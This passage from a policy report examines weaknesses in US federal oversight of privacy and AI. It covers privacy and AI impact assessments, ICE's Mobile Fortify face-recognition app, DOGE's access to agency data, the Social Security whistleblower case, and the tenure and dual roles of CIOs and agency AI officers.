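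Only six agencies always began privacy assessments early enough to affect decisions about the program or the system's design. The other 18 said they sometimes did. One said it frequently wrote them after the system was mostly or entirely complete. Experts told GAO that late assessments usually just describe the program as it is, and several said earlier discussions would be their top priority for reform.

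Thirteen agencies did not always know about every system that needed an assessment, and one of them never did. Several explained that the privacy office usually learns of a system through its security authorization, so the office may miss cloud services and old technology that a program puts to a new use. AI commonly enters agencies in both of these ways. In 2021 GAO had found that 13 of 14 agencies did not know which non-federal facial recognition systems their employees were using.

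Thirteen agencies could not always hold program offices accountable for starting privacy assessments on time. One official said program staff may see no value in the assessments. Experts knew of systems that seriously affected privacy and had run for years with an inaccurate assessment or none.

Twenty-one agencies lacked enough resources, and nine of them cited a shortage of staff. At DHS, 35 percent of the privacy office's positions were vacant. Twenty agencies had trouble applying privacy rules to new technology, often because they lacked federal guidance or expertise on subjects such as AI. These are the officials' own accounts, and managers who are asked about their problems usually say they lack money. Their admissions about late assessments are more persuasive because they reflect badly on the officials.

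The auditors suggested that Congress require a senior official dedicated to privacy at agencies without one. At 12 of the 24 agencies, the senior privacy official was the CIO or deputy CIO. DHS and the Justice Department, which the law requires to have dedicated officers, had generally thorough policies on compliance and coordination. Yet neither had a full strategy for managing privacy risk, and both had incomplete plans for monitoring privacy controls. A dedicated officer appears to help, but less than one might expect from the recommendation.

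### Why courts rarely enforce assessments

The history of environmental law suggests that courts can make agencies take a paperwork duty seriously. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects, and many agencies resisted it at first. Courts then halted projects whose studies were inadequate, and a White House council issued detailed rules. Congress modeled the privacy assessment roughly on these studies, but nobody had challenged a privacy assessment in court by 2008, according to Bamberger and Mulligan.

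The leading case since then is *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Commerce* (2019). EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, sued because the Commerce Department had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census without first completing the assessments that EPIC believed section 208 required. The federal appeals court in Washington ordered the case dismissed for lack of standing, because EPIC had not shown the kind of concrete injury needed to sue.

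EPIC had argued that its members were losing privacy, as well as information the law entitled them to. The court reasoned that Congress wrote section 208 to make agencies consider privacy, and did not give individuals a right to the information in an assessment. It also reasoned that a missing assessment did not by itself invade anyone's privacy. The court therefore never ruled on whether the department had broken the law.

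This reasoning makes section 208 very hard to enforce before a system does harm. People who can show that a system has misused their data may be able to sue, but by then an assessment is too late to protect them. People affected by a system may also not know it exists, since the missing assessment is often the public's best description of it.

Drafts are also hard to obtain. In 2006 a federal court refused EPIC's request for draft assessments of an airline passenger screening system, ruling that the drafts were part of the agency's internal deliberations. Section 208 provides no public comment period. If an agency buys a system without a formal rulemaking, the public may have no chance to object until the system is running.

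### Mobile Fortify

Even when privacy officials hear about a system in time, an agency may deploy it without the required assessment. DHS completed a threshold analysis of ICE's face recognition app, Mobile Fortify, in February 2025, about three months before agents began using it. According to EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), the analysis found that the app required a privacy impact assessment, but ICE had not conducted one specifically for the app by that November.

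Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper-thin oversight* reports that DHS policy calls for a full assessment when a mobile app collects sensitive information such as biometric identifiers and location data. Mobile Fortify collects faces, fingerprints and locations without notice or consent, but DHS treated the threshold analysis, a form meant to determine whether the app needed a full assessment, as enough to deploy it.

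Older assessments may cover some of the databases the app searches. But the public would learn little from an assessment of a border database about what happens when an agent photographs a stranger on the street. EPIC (2025) noted that people cannot opt out, and that ICE keeps the data for 15 years, even for US citizens.

WIRED reported in February 2026 that ICE and CBP's face-recognition app was not designed to reliably identify people in the street, and that DHS approved it only after abandoning its own privacy rules. WIRED cited an estimate that the app had been used more than 100,000 times, according to beSpacific's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*. Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) found that agents could search government databases holding more than 1.2 billion face images.

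Critics noticed the missing assessment, but ICE kept using the app. Nine Democratic senators had already urged the agency to stop in September 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, and EPIC's coalition sent its letter directly to the DHS chief privacy officer.

By June 2026 DHS was planning to spread face recognition well beyond its own agents. Cox (2026) reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE might give more than a thousand agencies a face recognition app for checking immigration status. Some local police already had access to an ICE app (Anderson 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*). A privacy assessment written after such an expansion could still recommend shorter retention or better notice, but it would be unlikely to affect the decision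 to scan faces at all.

### Is the AI impact assessment any better?

M-25-21 improves on section 208 in several ways and is weaker in others.

| | Privacy impact assessment | AI impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | Act of Congress | OMB memo |
| What triggers it | Identifiable personal information | A high-impact use of AI |
| Who decides whether a system needs one | At DHS, privacy officials who read the threshold analysis | An "appropriate" official, who notifies the AI officer if a listed use is not high-impact |
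| When it is due | Before the agency buys or builds the system | Before the agency deploys the system |
| Who reviews it | The CIO or an equivalent official | Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system |
| Publication | Required if practicable | No general requirement, though the use case inventory includes some answers |
| If it is missing | No stated penalty | The agency must stop the use, unless the AI officer waives the assessment or certifies a pilot |

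The most important improvement, shown in the last row, is that an AI officer who finds an unfinished assessment can cite a rule requiring the system to stop. A privacy officer can cite only a duty to write the document.

The AI assessment also covers more than privacy. A privacy assessment of the fraud score could accurately describe who sees the claims data and how the department protects it without revealing that the score wrongly flags people with rare conditions. The AI assessment is more likely to expose that problem because it includes questions about benefits and data quality. An independent reviewer is more likely to notice a weak answer than the CIO whose staff bought the system is.

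Agencies can avoid an AI assessment in much the same way as a privacy assessment, by deciding at the start that the system doesn't need one. DHS's privacy threshold analysis is a better design because it goes to privacy officials before anyone decides whether a full assessment is needed, while the AI officer is told only after the decision. The Mobile Fortify case suggests that giving the decision to a specialist helps only if the specialist can also require the full review.

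Late review is just as much of a problem. In January 2026, ICE began using OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants' resumes while it was still working on the tool's pre-deployment testing, impact assessment and independent review, according to FedScoop. M-25-21 did not yet require ICE to stop, because the deadline was not until April 2026. An agency that completes a "pre-deployment" test after deployment may satisfy the inventory form, but by then an untested tool has already scored applicants.

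The answers can also depend on who fills in the form. Techdirt's *ICE, CBP Knew Facial Recognition App Couldn’t Do What DHS Says* cites WIRED's finding that Customs and Border Protection considered its monitoring of Mobile Fortify sufficient, while ICE was still developing monitoring for the same app. The agencies may use the app differently, but outsiders cannot tell whether their safeguards actually differ without seeing the full assessments.

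Outsiders have even less power to enforce the AI assessment than the privacy one. EPIC at least had an act of Congress to cite when it sued the Commerce Department, but M-25-21 creates no rights for the public.

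## Independence from agency leadership

An officer who wants to stop a risky system may have to oppose the head of the agency, who can then shrink the officer's role or replace the officer. The DHS privacy officer has some legal protection against this, and AI officers have almost none. But in 2025, when agency leaders backed risky uses of data, legal protections mostly helped outsiders learn about those uses and rarely stopped them.

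### The privacy officer at Homeland Security

The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to appoint a senior official for privacy. Since 2004, it has required that official to report directly to the Secretary. Congress added several other protections in 2007.

The officer can see any department record that bears on the job, and can investigate whatever he or she thinks necessary. If DHS bought face recognition software, for example, the officer could subpoena the vendor's test results with the Secretary's approval. If the Secretary refuses a subpoena, the officer must tell two congressional committees within 30 days. The officer must also tell them if 45 days pass without a decision. Before investigating a possible abuse, the officer must offer the case to the department's inspector general, who has 30 days to decide whether to take it.

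The officer must report to Congress directly, without "prior comment or amendment" by anyone at DHS or OMB. A separate part of the U.S. Code also requires privacy and civil liberties officers at other departments to report at least once a year.

The Secretary can still remove the privacy officer or transfer the officer to another job. The law requires only that the Secretary promptly send both houses of Congress a written notice with the reasons, which makes a dismissal more embarrassing. The House had wanted to give the officer a five-year term and the power to issue subpoenas without the Secretary's approval. The Bush administration objected, and the Senate took both provisions out.

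### The Justice Department's 2008 opinion

The rule on direct reports had been law for less than six months when the executive branch decided that it need not always follow it. DHS and OMB had asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which issues legal opinions for the executive branch, whether their officials could still review the privacy officer's reports before Congress saw them. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of the Direct Reporting Requirement in Section 802(e)(1)* (2008) reached three conclusions:

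1. Officials may read a draft, because Congress prohibited only comments and amendments.
2. Officials may also comment on a draft if the officer remains free to ignore the comments and the final report does not reflect them.
3. If the President's review, carried out through DHS or OMB, calls for changes to the report, the law cannot require the officer to disregard them.

The third conclusion rests on the Constitution, which gives the executive power to the President. In the office's view, that power includes supervising subordinate officials, controlling what they tell Congress and protecting privileged information. The office cited many precedents, including a 1926 Supreme Court decision that Congress could not restrict the President's power to remove certain postmasters.

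The first two conclusions are defensible readings of the text. The third largely defeats the law's purpose, which the Office of Legal Counsel itself described as ensuring that the report reflects the officer's views and not those of other officials. If the officer wrote that a surveillance program broke privacy law and the Secretary's staff removed the sentence, Congress might never know. The worry about classified information is reasonable, but redacting secrets would address it without letting officials rewrite the officer's conclusions.

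The opinion is the executive branch's view of its own powers, and a court might disagree. Even so, the Secretary told Congress in March 2008 that DHS had adopted a policy of not enforcing the rule, for the reasons given in the opinion. The opinion dealt only with reports, so it did not affect the duty to explain a removal.

### Data protection officers in Europe

European Union law protects a similar official from the employer more directly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires most public bodies and many companies to have a data protection officer. Under Article 38, the employer may not tell the officer how to carry out the required tasks, and may not dismiss or penalize the officer for performing them. The employer must also provide the necessary resources and involve the officer properly and in good time in all issues that concern personal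 data. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

These rules would have helped with several problems that American privacy officials described to GAO in 2022, such as late notice and staff shortages. But they don't give the data protection officer a veto over the use of a system. The officer advises the employer and monitors its compliance, and the employer makes the decision.

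Protecting an officer from dismissal can also keep the wrong person in the job. The EU's Court of Justice considered this problem in February 2023 in a case about X-FAB Dresden, a German chipmaker. The company's data protection officer also chaired its works council, the elected body that represents employees. X-FAB removed him as data protection officer because it considered the two roles incompatible, and he sued. German law allowed removal only for "just cause", a stricter standard than the GDPR's.

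The court ruled that countries may add this kind of protection, as long as it doesn't keep in place an officer who can no longer do the job independently. It also ruled that a conflict of interest can exist if the officer's other duties involve deciding why and how the organization processes personal data. National courts must judge each case on its facts.

By that standard, a CIO who chooses an agency's systems probably could not serve as its data protection officer. Yet many large US agencies combine the two roles. The advantage is that a CIO can change a system as well as criticize it. But a CIO who finds a privacy flaw may have to admit to having approved the system.

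### Does it matter whom the officer reports to?

Reformers often propose that an officer report directly to the agency head, reasoning that the officer will then hear about decisions early and have the standing to influence them. When GAO surveyed the CIOs of 27 major departments and agencies in 2004, the law already generally required CIOs to report this way. Nineteen said they did, and the other eight reported to another senior official, such as a deputy secretary.

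Of the 19 with a direct line, 15 considered it important. One said that it was hard to influence budgets and policy without it. The eight without a direct line were more divided:

| View of reporting to the agency head | CIOs without a direct line |
|---|---|
| Important or critical | 3 |
| Generally important, but their own arrangement worked well | 2 |
| Not important | 2 |
| Very important to report to at least a deputy secretary | 1 |

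People tend to value an arrangement that gives them status, and those without it have some reason to say they manage well, so the survey doesn't settle whether reporting directly to the agency head improves results. It does show that the formal reporting line can be misleading, because eight of the 19 CIOs who reported to the agency head also reported to another executive for day-to-day work. One former IT executive told the auditors that an officer's place in the organization did not matter if the officer had credibility.

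The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes how the Pentagon has since moved its AI leadership up the hierarchy and then down. In 2018 the department set up an AI center under its CIO. In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered a new office to succeed the center, and its head, the chief digital and AI officer, reported directly to her. She later said she had wanted that officer to be "empowered". On August 14, 2025, her successor, Steve Feinberg, moved the office under the undersecretary for research and engineering.

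Feinberg's memo described the move as a way to speed up AI adoption by bringing research, engineering and use in the field closer together. Supporters called the combined organization a "powerful innovation engine". Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the 2018 AI center, thought the message to the armed forces was that AI "isn't a priority". The Congressional Research Service calls the move "an effective demotion".

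A precedent supports Shanahan. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, once reported to the same undersecretary, and senior officials reportedly said this had "impeded its influence". Congress later required its director to report directly to the Secretary. But an AI officer could easily get more help from an undersecretary who cares about AI than from a busy deputy secretary the officer rarely sees.

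Both sides mainly argued about how quickly the Pentagon would adopt AI. For oversight, the more important change is that the AI officer now works for the official in charge of developing new technology. If the officer thinks a system needs more testing, they may first have to persuade the person who wants to put it into use. The previous reporting line rested only on a memo from Hicks, and Feinberg ended it with another memo less than four years later.

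### DOGE and the missing records

On January 20, 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to modernize federal technology and improve efficiency. It had a central organization in the White House and teams inside the agencies. His order required agency heads to take all necessary steps to give the central organization "full and prompt access" to unclassified records and IT systems. A CIO or privacy officer who tried to limit this access therefore risked conflict with both the agency head and the President.

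GAO's *DOGE* (2026) reports on an 18-month audit of six agencies. Four of them said that their DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems used to manage contracts, grants, personnel and finances. The systems contained personal information, but the auditors could not establish whether team members could view or change it because the agencies did not supply enough records. The auditors concluded that Congress and the public "lack assurance" that the six agencies had the controls needed to ensure that DOGE teams secured the information.

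| Agency | What it gave the auditors about safeguards |
|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Evidence that six DOGE team members received a privacy briefing and four finished security training |
| Education | Signed IT rules for five of six team members |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Evidence of one background check in progress and one from 2017, without confirmation that the 2017 result was favorable |
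| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Nothing |
| Small Business Administration | Nothing, and no list of systems |
| Veterans Affairs | Nothing, and no list of systems |

Bracken (2026), in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*, reports that the first three agencies in the table cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information as reasons for withholding it. The consumer bureau also complained of "an undue burden on its operations". NOAA's general counsel questioned GAO's authority to conduct an audit requested by a committee's ranking member (its senior minority-party member). DiMolfetta (2026), in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*, reports that two agencies challenged the auditors' authority.

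GAO replied that it had a clear legal right to the records, that these and other agencies had routinely given it similar information, and that it would protect anything sensitive. That is a strong answer to the concern about secrecy. Lawsuits are a more understandable reason for caution, but they don't explain why two agencies failed to respond.

Missing records do not prove that DOGE misused the data. In April 2026 the auditors reported no evidence that DOGE staff, who had asked for access, had entered any of the National Labor Relations Board's personnel systems. But at the Treasury, GAO found that a DOGE employee had sent payment information to another agency's DOGE team without encrypting it or getting approval. The Treasury bureau that runs the payment systems had not put all the required controls in place. GAO reported that by September the bureau had carried out none of the auditors'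 six recommendations.

The auditors work for Congress, so no agency head can fire them, and they have a legal right to agency records. This independence let them publish an unwelcome finding about the White House's initiative, but they still didn't get the documents. The report on the six agencies also gives little indication of whether any CIO or privacy officer had objected to the access, which would be the most useful thing to know about officers under pressure from above.

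### The chief data officer at Social Security

A conflict between an officer and agency leadership at the Social Security Administration is documented in much more detail. Charles Borges, a Navy veteran and career civil servant, became the agency's chief data officer in January 2025. On August 26 his lawyers sent the Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025) to Congress and the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower complaints. The project is a nonprofit that represents whistleblowers and is unrelated to GAO.

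The disclosure concerns a database called Numident, which holds the information that people submit when they apply for a Social Security card, including their parents' names and Social Security numbers. According to Borges, the main events were these:

1. On June 10, 2025, a DOGE-affiliated employee asked for a cloud environment that could hold Numident data. DOGE staff soon asked to administer it themselves.
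2. On June 12 a career official in the CIO's office rated the request as high-risk, and warned that unauthorized access to Numident would have a "catastrophic impact". The official recommended not using real data, letting the agency's infrastructure staff enforce security policy and obtaining a formal authorization to operate.
3. On June 25 Michael Russo, a former CIO of the agency whom Borges describes as DOGE-affiliated, approved copying the live data.
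4. On July 15 the CIO, Aram Moghaddassi, who had earlier worked for DOGE, gave the project a provisional authorization. He wrote that the business need outweighed the security risk and that "I accept all risks".

Borges said his job required full visibility into such systems but that he lacked it here. He began asking questions in August. Some staff in the CIO's office sent him documents, but he learned that the agency's lawyers had advised employees not to respond to him.

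The agency disputed most of this. In a September letter to Senate Finance Committee Chairman Mike Crapo, Social Security Commissioner Bisignano (2025) wrote that the acting chief of information security had reviewed the allegation and concluded that it was unfounded.

| Issue | Borges | The agency |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data was | In a copy that DOGE-affiliated staff controlled | On a secured server in the agency's cloud, where it had historically kept this data |
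| Approval | Officials bypassed normal safeguards | The process did not differ from the standard one |
| Monitoring | No independent tracking of who used the copy | Continuous monitoring |
| Harm | A serious risk of exposure | No unauthorized access, leak or sharing |
| Response to his concerns | Lawyers told staff not to answer him | Two executives interviewed him, and senior staff reviewed his allegation |

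Both accounts could be partly right. The agency's normal process lets a CIO accept a risk, so Moghaddassi could have followed the procedure while ignoring his own staff's advice. But Bisignano did not mention the written risk rating or the CIO's acceptance of the risk in his letter, and these are the strongest evidence in the disclosure. He fairly points out that Borges had not raised the matter with security colleagues before August, though Borges could hardly have done so before he heard about the project.

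This case also shows the danger of relying on a strong CIO. A CIO is supposed to check risky projects, but here a CIO with a background in DOGE accepted the risks of a project that DOGE-affiliated staff wanted. The same could happen with AI projects under M-25-21.

Borges resigned three days after the disclosure. The Associated Press's *Social Security whistleblower who claims DOGE mishandled Americans’ sensitive data resigns* (2025) reports that he described "exclusion, isolation, internal strife, and a culture of fear". The Handbasket published his resignation e-mail, in which he called his departure involuntary. The agency declined to comment on the resignation.

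Other officials had left earlier in the same conflict. According to the Government Accountability Project, acting commissioner Michelle King resigned in February 2025 after refusing to give DOGE sensitive records. A chief data officer had little chance of resisting the White House if the acting head of an agency could not.

### What emerged afterward

A federal court restricted DOGE's access to Social Security data in March 2025, and the Social Security Administration told the court it had complied. The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions in June while the case continued. In January 2026, the Justice Department corrected several of the agency's statements to the court. According to Garcia (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, the department disclosed, among other things, that a DOGE team member had searched for personal information in the Numident database. He accused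 agency staff of lying to the court.

*Senators push Bisignano on DOGE's SSA moves after 'inadequate responses'* (Bracken, 2026) reports that DOGE's handling of personal data violated a court order. A DOGE staff member also sent people outside the Social Security Administration an encrypted file that may have contained the names and addresses of about 1,000 people. In July 2026, two Democratic senators complained that the agency still could not say with certainty what data DOGE had shared.

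The agency blamed its former leaders. Bisignano (2026) wrote in February that the acting CIO who had signed a data-sharing agreement with an outside group had left in June 2025. He said the agency had searched e-mails and examined hardware, and had found no evidence that any data had reached the group. He said it had referred the matter to the Office of Special Counsel as a possible violation of the Hatch Act, which limits federal employees' political activity. Bisignano had also created the positions of chief risk officer and chief of security, who both report directly to him.

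These corrections support Borges's claim that DOGE's access continued despite the court's order. They do not settle his main allegation, which concerns the cloud copy that officials approved that summer. The agency found the errors while collecting documents for lawsuits and audits, so courts and outside reviewers deserve much of the credit for exposing them.

Borges had two kinds of legal protection. The Evidence Act required the agency to have a chief data officer, but it did not ensure that anyone would tell him about a major new use of the agency's data. Whistleblower law gave him a lawful way to reach Congress, and within about two weeks the Republican chairman of a Senate committee was asking the agency for answers. That access was a benefit, but the law did not stop the project, and any remedy for retaliation would have come too late to keep him in the job.

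Homeland Security's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties is a simpler example of the limits of statutory protection. In March 2025 the department moved to lay off nearly all of the office's staff, arguing that the office and two others had obstructed immigration enforcement with bureaucratic hurdles. After advocacy groups sued, the department said it would continue to perform the functions the law required. The office survived, partly because of the statute, but lost most of the people who had investigated complaints.

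### What an AI officer can rely on

AI officers don't have even the limited protections that Congress gave the DHS privacy officer.

| | DHS privacy officer | European data protection officer | Agency AI officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the post | Act of Congress | EU regulation | OMB memo |
| Reports to | The Secretary | The highest level of management | No one in particular under the memo |
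| Removal | Allowed, but the Secretary must give Congress the reasons | Prohibited as punishment for doing the job | No special limit or notice |
| Power to demand information | All relevant department records, and subpoenas if the Secretary approves | Access to personal data and the systems that process it | No subpoena power |
| Outside audience | Congress, though the executive claims a right to edit reports | The national data protection authority | OMB |

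AI officers who are career civil servants have the same general protections against firing and retaliation as other career employees. But an agency can remove an AI officer from the role without firing them, by giving the title to someone else and leaving the former officer in another job at the same pay.

OMB is also a weak substitute for Congress as an outside audience for an AI officer's waiver reports, because it serves the President. If the White House wants agencies to adopt a system quickly, OMB may be unsympathetic to an officer trying to delay it.

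### A trusted officer or a protected one

There is a good case that an AI officer should worry less about protection from removal and more about earning the trust of the agency's leaders. An officer's advice is useful only if people ask for it. Suppose the manager of the benefits department's anti-fraud program wants to use the fraud score and the secretary has no opinion. An officer who talks to the secretary every week can probably get the manager to wait for better tests, while one who is hard to remove but never invited to meetings might not hear about the score until it is suspending payments.

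The DHS privacy office lost influence after Kelly and Secretary Ridge left, although its statute remained in place. Some of the CIOs and former executives who spoke to GAO in 2004 thought political appointees could be more effective than career officials because they might have more access to the agency's head. Others preferred career officials because they were more likely to understand the agency and its culture.

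The secretary's trust is much less useful to an AI officer when the secretary wants the system. If the secretary has promised on television to catch cheats with AI, a trusted officer may still be able to raise the false accusations in private, and may be taken more seriously than a stranger would. But the officer knows that the relationship depends on not objecting too often. Moghaddassi presumably had the confidence of Social Security's leaders, and he approved the project his staff had warned about.

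Most risky AI purchases probably start with a program manager, not the secretary, so I expect the secretary's trust in the AI officer to prevent more harm in everyday oversight than legal protection does. Protection matters most in the rarer cases where the secretary favors a system that could hurt many people. Some protections are also compatible with trust. A duty to tell Congress why an AI officer left would not make a secretary trust the officer any less, but it would make it harder to quietly replace one who had just refused a waiver.

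## Tenure, staff and money

CIOs have typically left after two or three years, and many AI officers have left sooner, so a program manager who dislikes an officer's answer can often wait for the next one. AI officers also tend to have a second job and very few staff.

### How long CIOs stay

In 2004 GAO put the median tenure of a federal CIO at about two years. Nextgov's *Average tenure for agency CIOs is hovering at two years, GAO says* reports that the figure was the same in 2011, but the share who stayed at least three years had dropped from 35 to 25 percent. For 2012 to 2017, GAO's *CIO Management Responsibilities Remain a Challenge for Most Agencies* (2018) gives a median of about 20 months for permanent and acting CIOs together. MeriTalk reports a median of 32 months for permanent CIOs.

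CIOs and former IT executives most often told the auditors that a CIO needs three to five years to be effective. The table shows that range minus each typical tenure.

| CIOs counted | Typical time in office | Shortfall against three years | Shortfall against five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent federal CIOs who left between 1996 and 2004 | 24 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| Federal CIOs in the 2011 review | 24 months | 12 months | 36 months |
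| Permanent and acting federal CIOs who left between 2012 and 2017 | 20 months | 16 months | 40 months |
| Permanent federal CIOs only, 2012 to 2017 | 32 months | 4 months | 28 months |
| Private-sector CIOs surveyed for a 2022 report | 72 months (average) | None | None |

The 24-month and 20-month figures aren't directly comparable because they count different people. According to GAO's 2004 testimony, the 24-month median covered only permanent CIOs, while the 20-month figure also includes acting ones. The median for permanent CIOs from 2012 to 2017 was 32 months, so they may have been staying longer. The 20-month figure is still the better guide to how often a program manager has to deal with someone new, because an acting CIO signs the same papers as a permanent one.

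Medians like these can also mislead because they include only people who have left. Suppose five agencies appoint CIOs on the same day. One leaves after a year and another after two, and the other three are still there after five years. The median completed term is 18 months, although most of the group have served more than three times as long. The problem is worst for a new post, where nobody has had time to complete a long term.

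The private-sector average comes from GAO's *Chief Information Officers* (2022), which surveyed CIOs at companies comparable in size to the largest agencies. Only 71 of the 488 CIOs surveyed responded, and the auditors warn that the results may not apply to other CIOs. The survey asked how long respondents had been in their current job, and a few who had stayed for 20 years could raise the average considerably. CIOs probably do stay longer at companies than at agencies, but the difference is probably smaller than six years versus two.

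Federal CIOs gave the auditors several reasons for leaving: stress, promotion to a larger agency, and, for political appointees, a new president. A CIO can leave for any of these reasons without being dismissed, so a rule against unfair dismissal would do little to lengthen the typical term.

### What a short term costs

The federal budget calendar is one reason CIOs need three to five years in the job. Agencies normally send OMB their requests about a year before the money becomes available. A CIO who starts in January 2027 is too late to shape the fiscal 2028 request. The first budget this CIO can plan from the beginning is fiscal 2029's, which starts in October 2028, 21 months after the CIO's first day. A CIO who serves the median 20 months would leave a month before that money became available.

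Projects last even longer. If a new person takes over every 20 months, a five-year contract passes through three CIOs. A ten-year modernization like the one the Farm Service Agency halted in 2014 would pass through about four, even if all were permanent and each stayed 32 months. Each newcomer has to learn which contractor has missed deadlines and which warnings the last CIO gave. The same officials thought a major change in a large public organization takes five to seven years, or roughly two to two and a half typical permanent terms.

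It is harder to show that turnover makes projects fail. The auditors concluded that short terms can reduce a CIO's effectiveness, but they relied mainly on the opinions of CIOs and former executives. They did not compare the cost or delay of projects under long-serving and short-serving CIOs. Even if projects did better under long-serving CIOs, failing projects might have driven some of the short-serving ones out. In the private-sector survey, CIOs with more authority over technology decisions had the longest tenures, but it is similarly unclear whether authority persuades CIOs to stay or companies give more authority to those who have stayed.

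Turnover seems to be one reason the Small Business Administration published no AI inventory from 2021 through 2024. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that officials could not fully explain the gap to auditors, but cited poor documentation and turnover among the responsible staff. Some had also believed the agency had no AI to report, although it was using at least one system that qualified. The agency published its first inventory in March 2026, after its CIO post had changed hands several times in early 2025, according to FedScoop. The current CIO is also the AI officer.

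Turnover was only one of the agency's reasons, and better records would have reduced the damage. A new officer can take over a well-documented waiver in an afternoon. But M-25-21 doesn't require anyone to record the requests an officer refused. A program office that was refused a waiver in June could ask the successor in September, and the successor might not know about the first request.

Some of an AI officer's work does not need years of preparation. If the benefits department asks to suspend payments without an appeal process, a competent newcomer can refuse on the first day. The officer needs more time to find systems that nobody has reported and to earn the support of people with more power. In the 2018 review, one CIO said the agency head's support made it possible to cancel a troubled project and move its money to security. A CIO in the first month is less likely to have that support.

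### Counting the AI officers

GovCIO Media's roster of AI leaders, updated on October 19, 2026, covers 25 agencies besides the White House.

| Status of the AI officer | Agencies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Named, without "acting" in the AI title | Agriculture, Commerce, Defense, Education, Environmental Protection Agency, Federal Trade Commission, Food and Drug Administration, General Services Administration, Interior, Labor, Treasury | 11 |
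| Acting | Health and Human Services, NASA, National Science Foundation, Office of Personnel Management, State, Transportation, Veterans Affairs | 7 |
| Unknown | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Energy, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, Justice, Social Security Administration | 6 |
| "N/A" | National Archives | 1 |

Twenty-one of the 25 are CFO Act agencies, and 12 of those had an acting or unknown AI officer. Some of the named officers may no longer hold the post. For example, the Interior Department's compliance plan lists an AI officer who has had a different title on his LinkedIn page since February.

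An agency whose AI officer is listed as "unknown" may still have one. It may not have published the name, or a journalist may have missed a recent appointment. But an unnamed officer is hard for an outside researcher or a worried employee to contact, and agencies used to be more open. In October 2024, all 24 CFO Act agencies had publicly named their officers. By mid-2025, the White House had taken down its public list, and FedScoop's *Here are the agency officials leading AI deployment under Trump* identified only 17 of roughly two dozen. The departments of Justice and the Interior declined to name theirs.

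Agency AI officers have also changed quickly. Nine of the officers named in that article worked at agencies that are also in the 2026 roster. A little over a year later, four of the nine were still listed, at Agriculture, Commerce, the General Services Administration and the Treasury. Four other agencies had a new officer, and the Energy Department's officer was unknown. Health and Human Services has had three acting officers in a row. The first was a Yale undergraduate when the department selected him, and the second was the department's CIO.

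The 2026 roster gives rough start and end dates for six former AI officers:

- Lisa Einstein at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency: about six months
- Thu Williams, acting, at the National Science Foundation: nine months
- Jonathan Mayer at the Justice Department: about a year
- Jeremy Walsh at the Food and Drug Administration: a little over a year
- Antoine McCord at Homeland Security: about 17 months
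- Mark Gray at the Federal Trade Commission: about three years

The median tenure of these six AI officers is a little over a year, well below the figure for CIOs. The comparison is unfair to AI officers because the post is too new for anyone to have served much more than three years. The median excludes the officers at Agriculture and the General Services Administration, who have been in the post since 2023 and haven't left. The presidency also changed hands midway through the period. Still, most of the six left before they could have planned a budget and then spent it.

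McCord's departure is the most worrying. Homeland Security has several of the government's most disputed AI systems, including Mobile Fortify. McCord left in August 2026, a month before the AI officer gained the power to waive the department's bans on some AI uses. The roster listed an acting CIO but no AI officer, so in October the public could not tell who held the new power.

Brookings' October 2026 study of 27 former AI officers found that the job mostly reinforces people's existing careers and rarely redirects them. This helps recruitment, because a data specialist can take the post without giving up a career in data. It may also affect how officers behave, since those who expect to keep working with the same agencies and vendors have a reason to avoid a reputation for blocking projects. A reputation for careful work could also help them, though, and officers' later jobs can't show which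 motive was stronger.

### One person with two jobs

*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) provides the best baseline for AI officers. Researchers from Stanford and the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how government works, looked for AI officers at 266 agencies. As of October 20, 2024, they could identify one at 80 of them, or 30 percent. That share is low largely because many of the 266 are bureaus within larger departments. Among agencies that are not part of a larger one, 76 percent had named an officer.

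Of the 80 officers, 71 (89 percent) also held another job. CIOs made up 29 percent of all 80 and chief data officers 15 percent. Young's memo was still in force, so AI was supposed to be a primary role at the largest agencies, but agencies evidently still gave the post to people who already had a senior job.

Little seems to have changed since. Of the 17 officers that FedScoop identified in 2025, five were also CIOs, five had data leadership roles and three were chief technology officers. In July 2026, GovCIO Media & Research's *Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats* found that at least 11 of the 15 cabinet departments had combined one or more of their chief technology posts. It lists eight departments where the AI officer had another role. At the White House, Gregory Barbaccia was federal CIO at OMB while holding two posts at the General Services Administration. *Greg Barbaccia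 to leave federal CIO role at end of August* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that an OMB spokesperson also called him "Chief AI Officer".

Agencies had sensible reasons to give the AI officer role to someone who already held another post. In 2024 they had 60 days to name an AI officer and usually no new money to pay one. An existing official knew the agency's systems and the people who ran them. One AI officer told Wang and colleagues that an organization may resist creating another separate executive post. Others said that a small agency might not have enough AI work to fill a full-time job. Taka Ariga, who held three posts at once at the Office of Personnel Management, told GovCIO Media & Research that combining roles can speed up decisions and clarify who is accountable.

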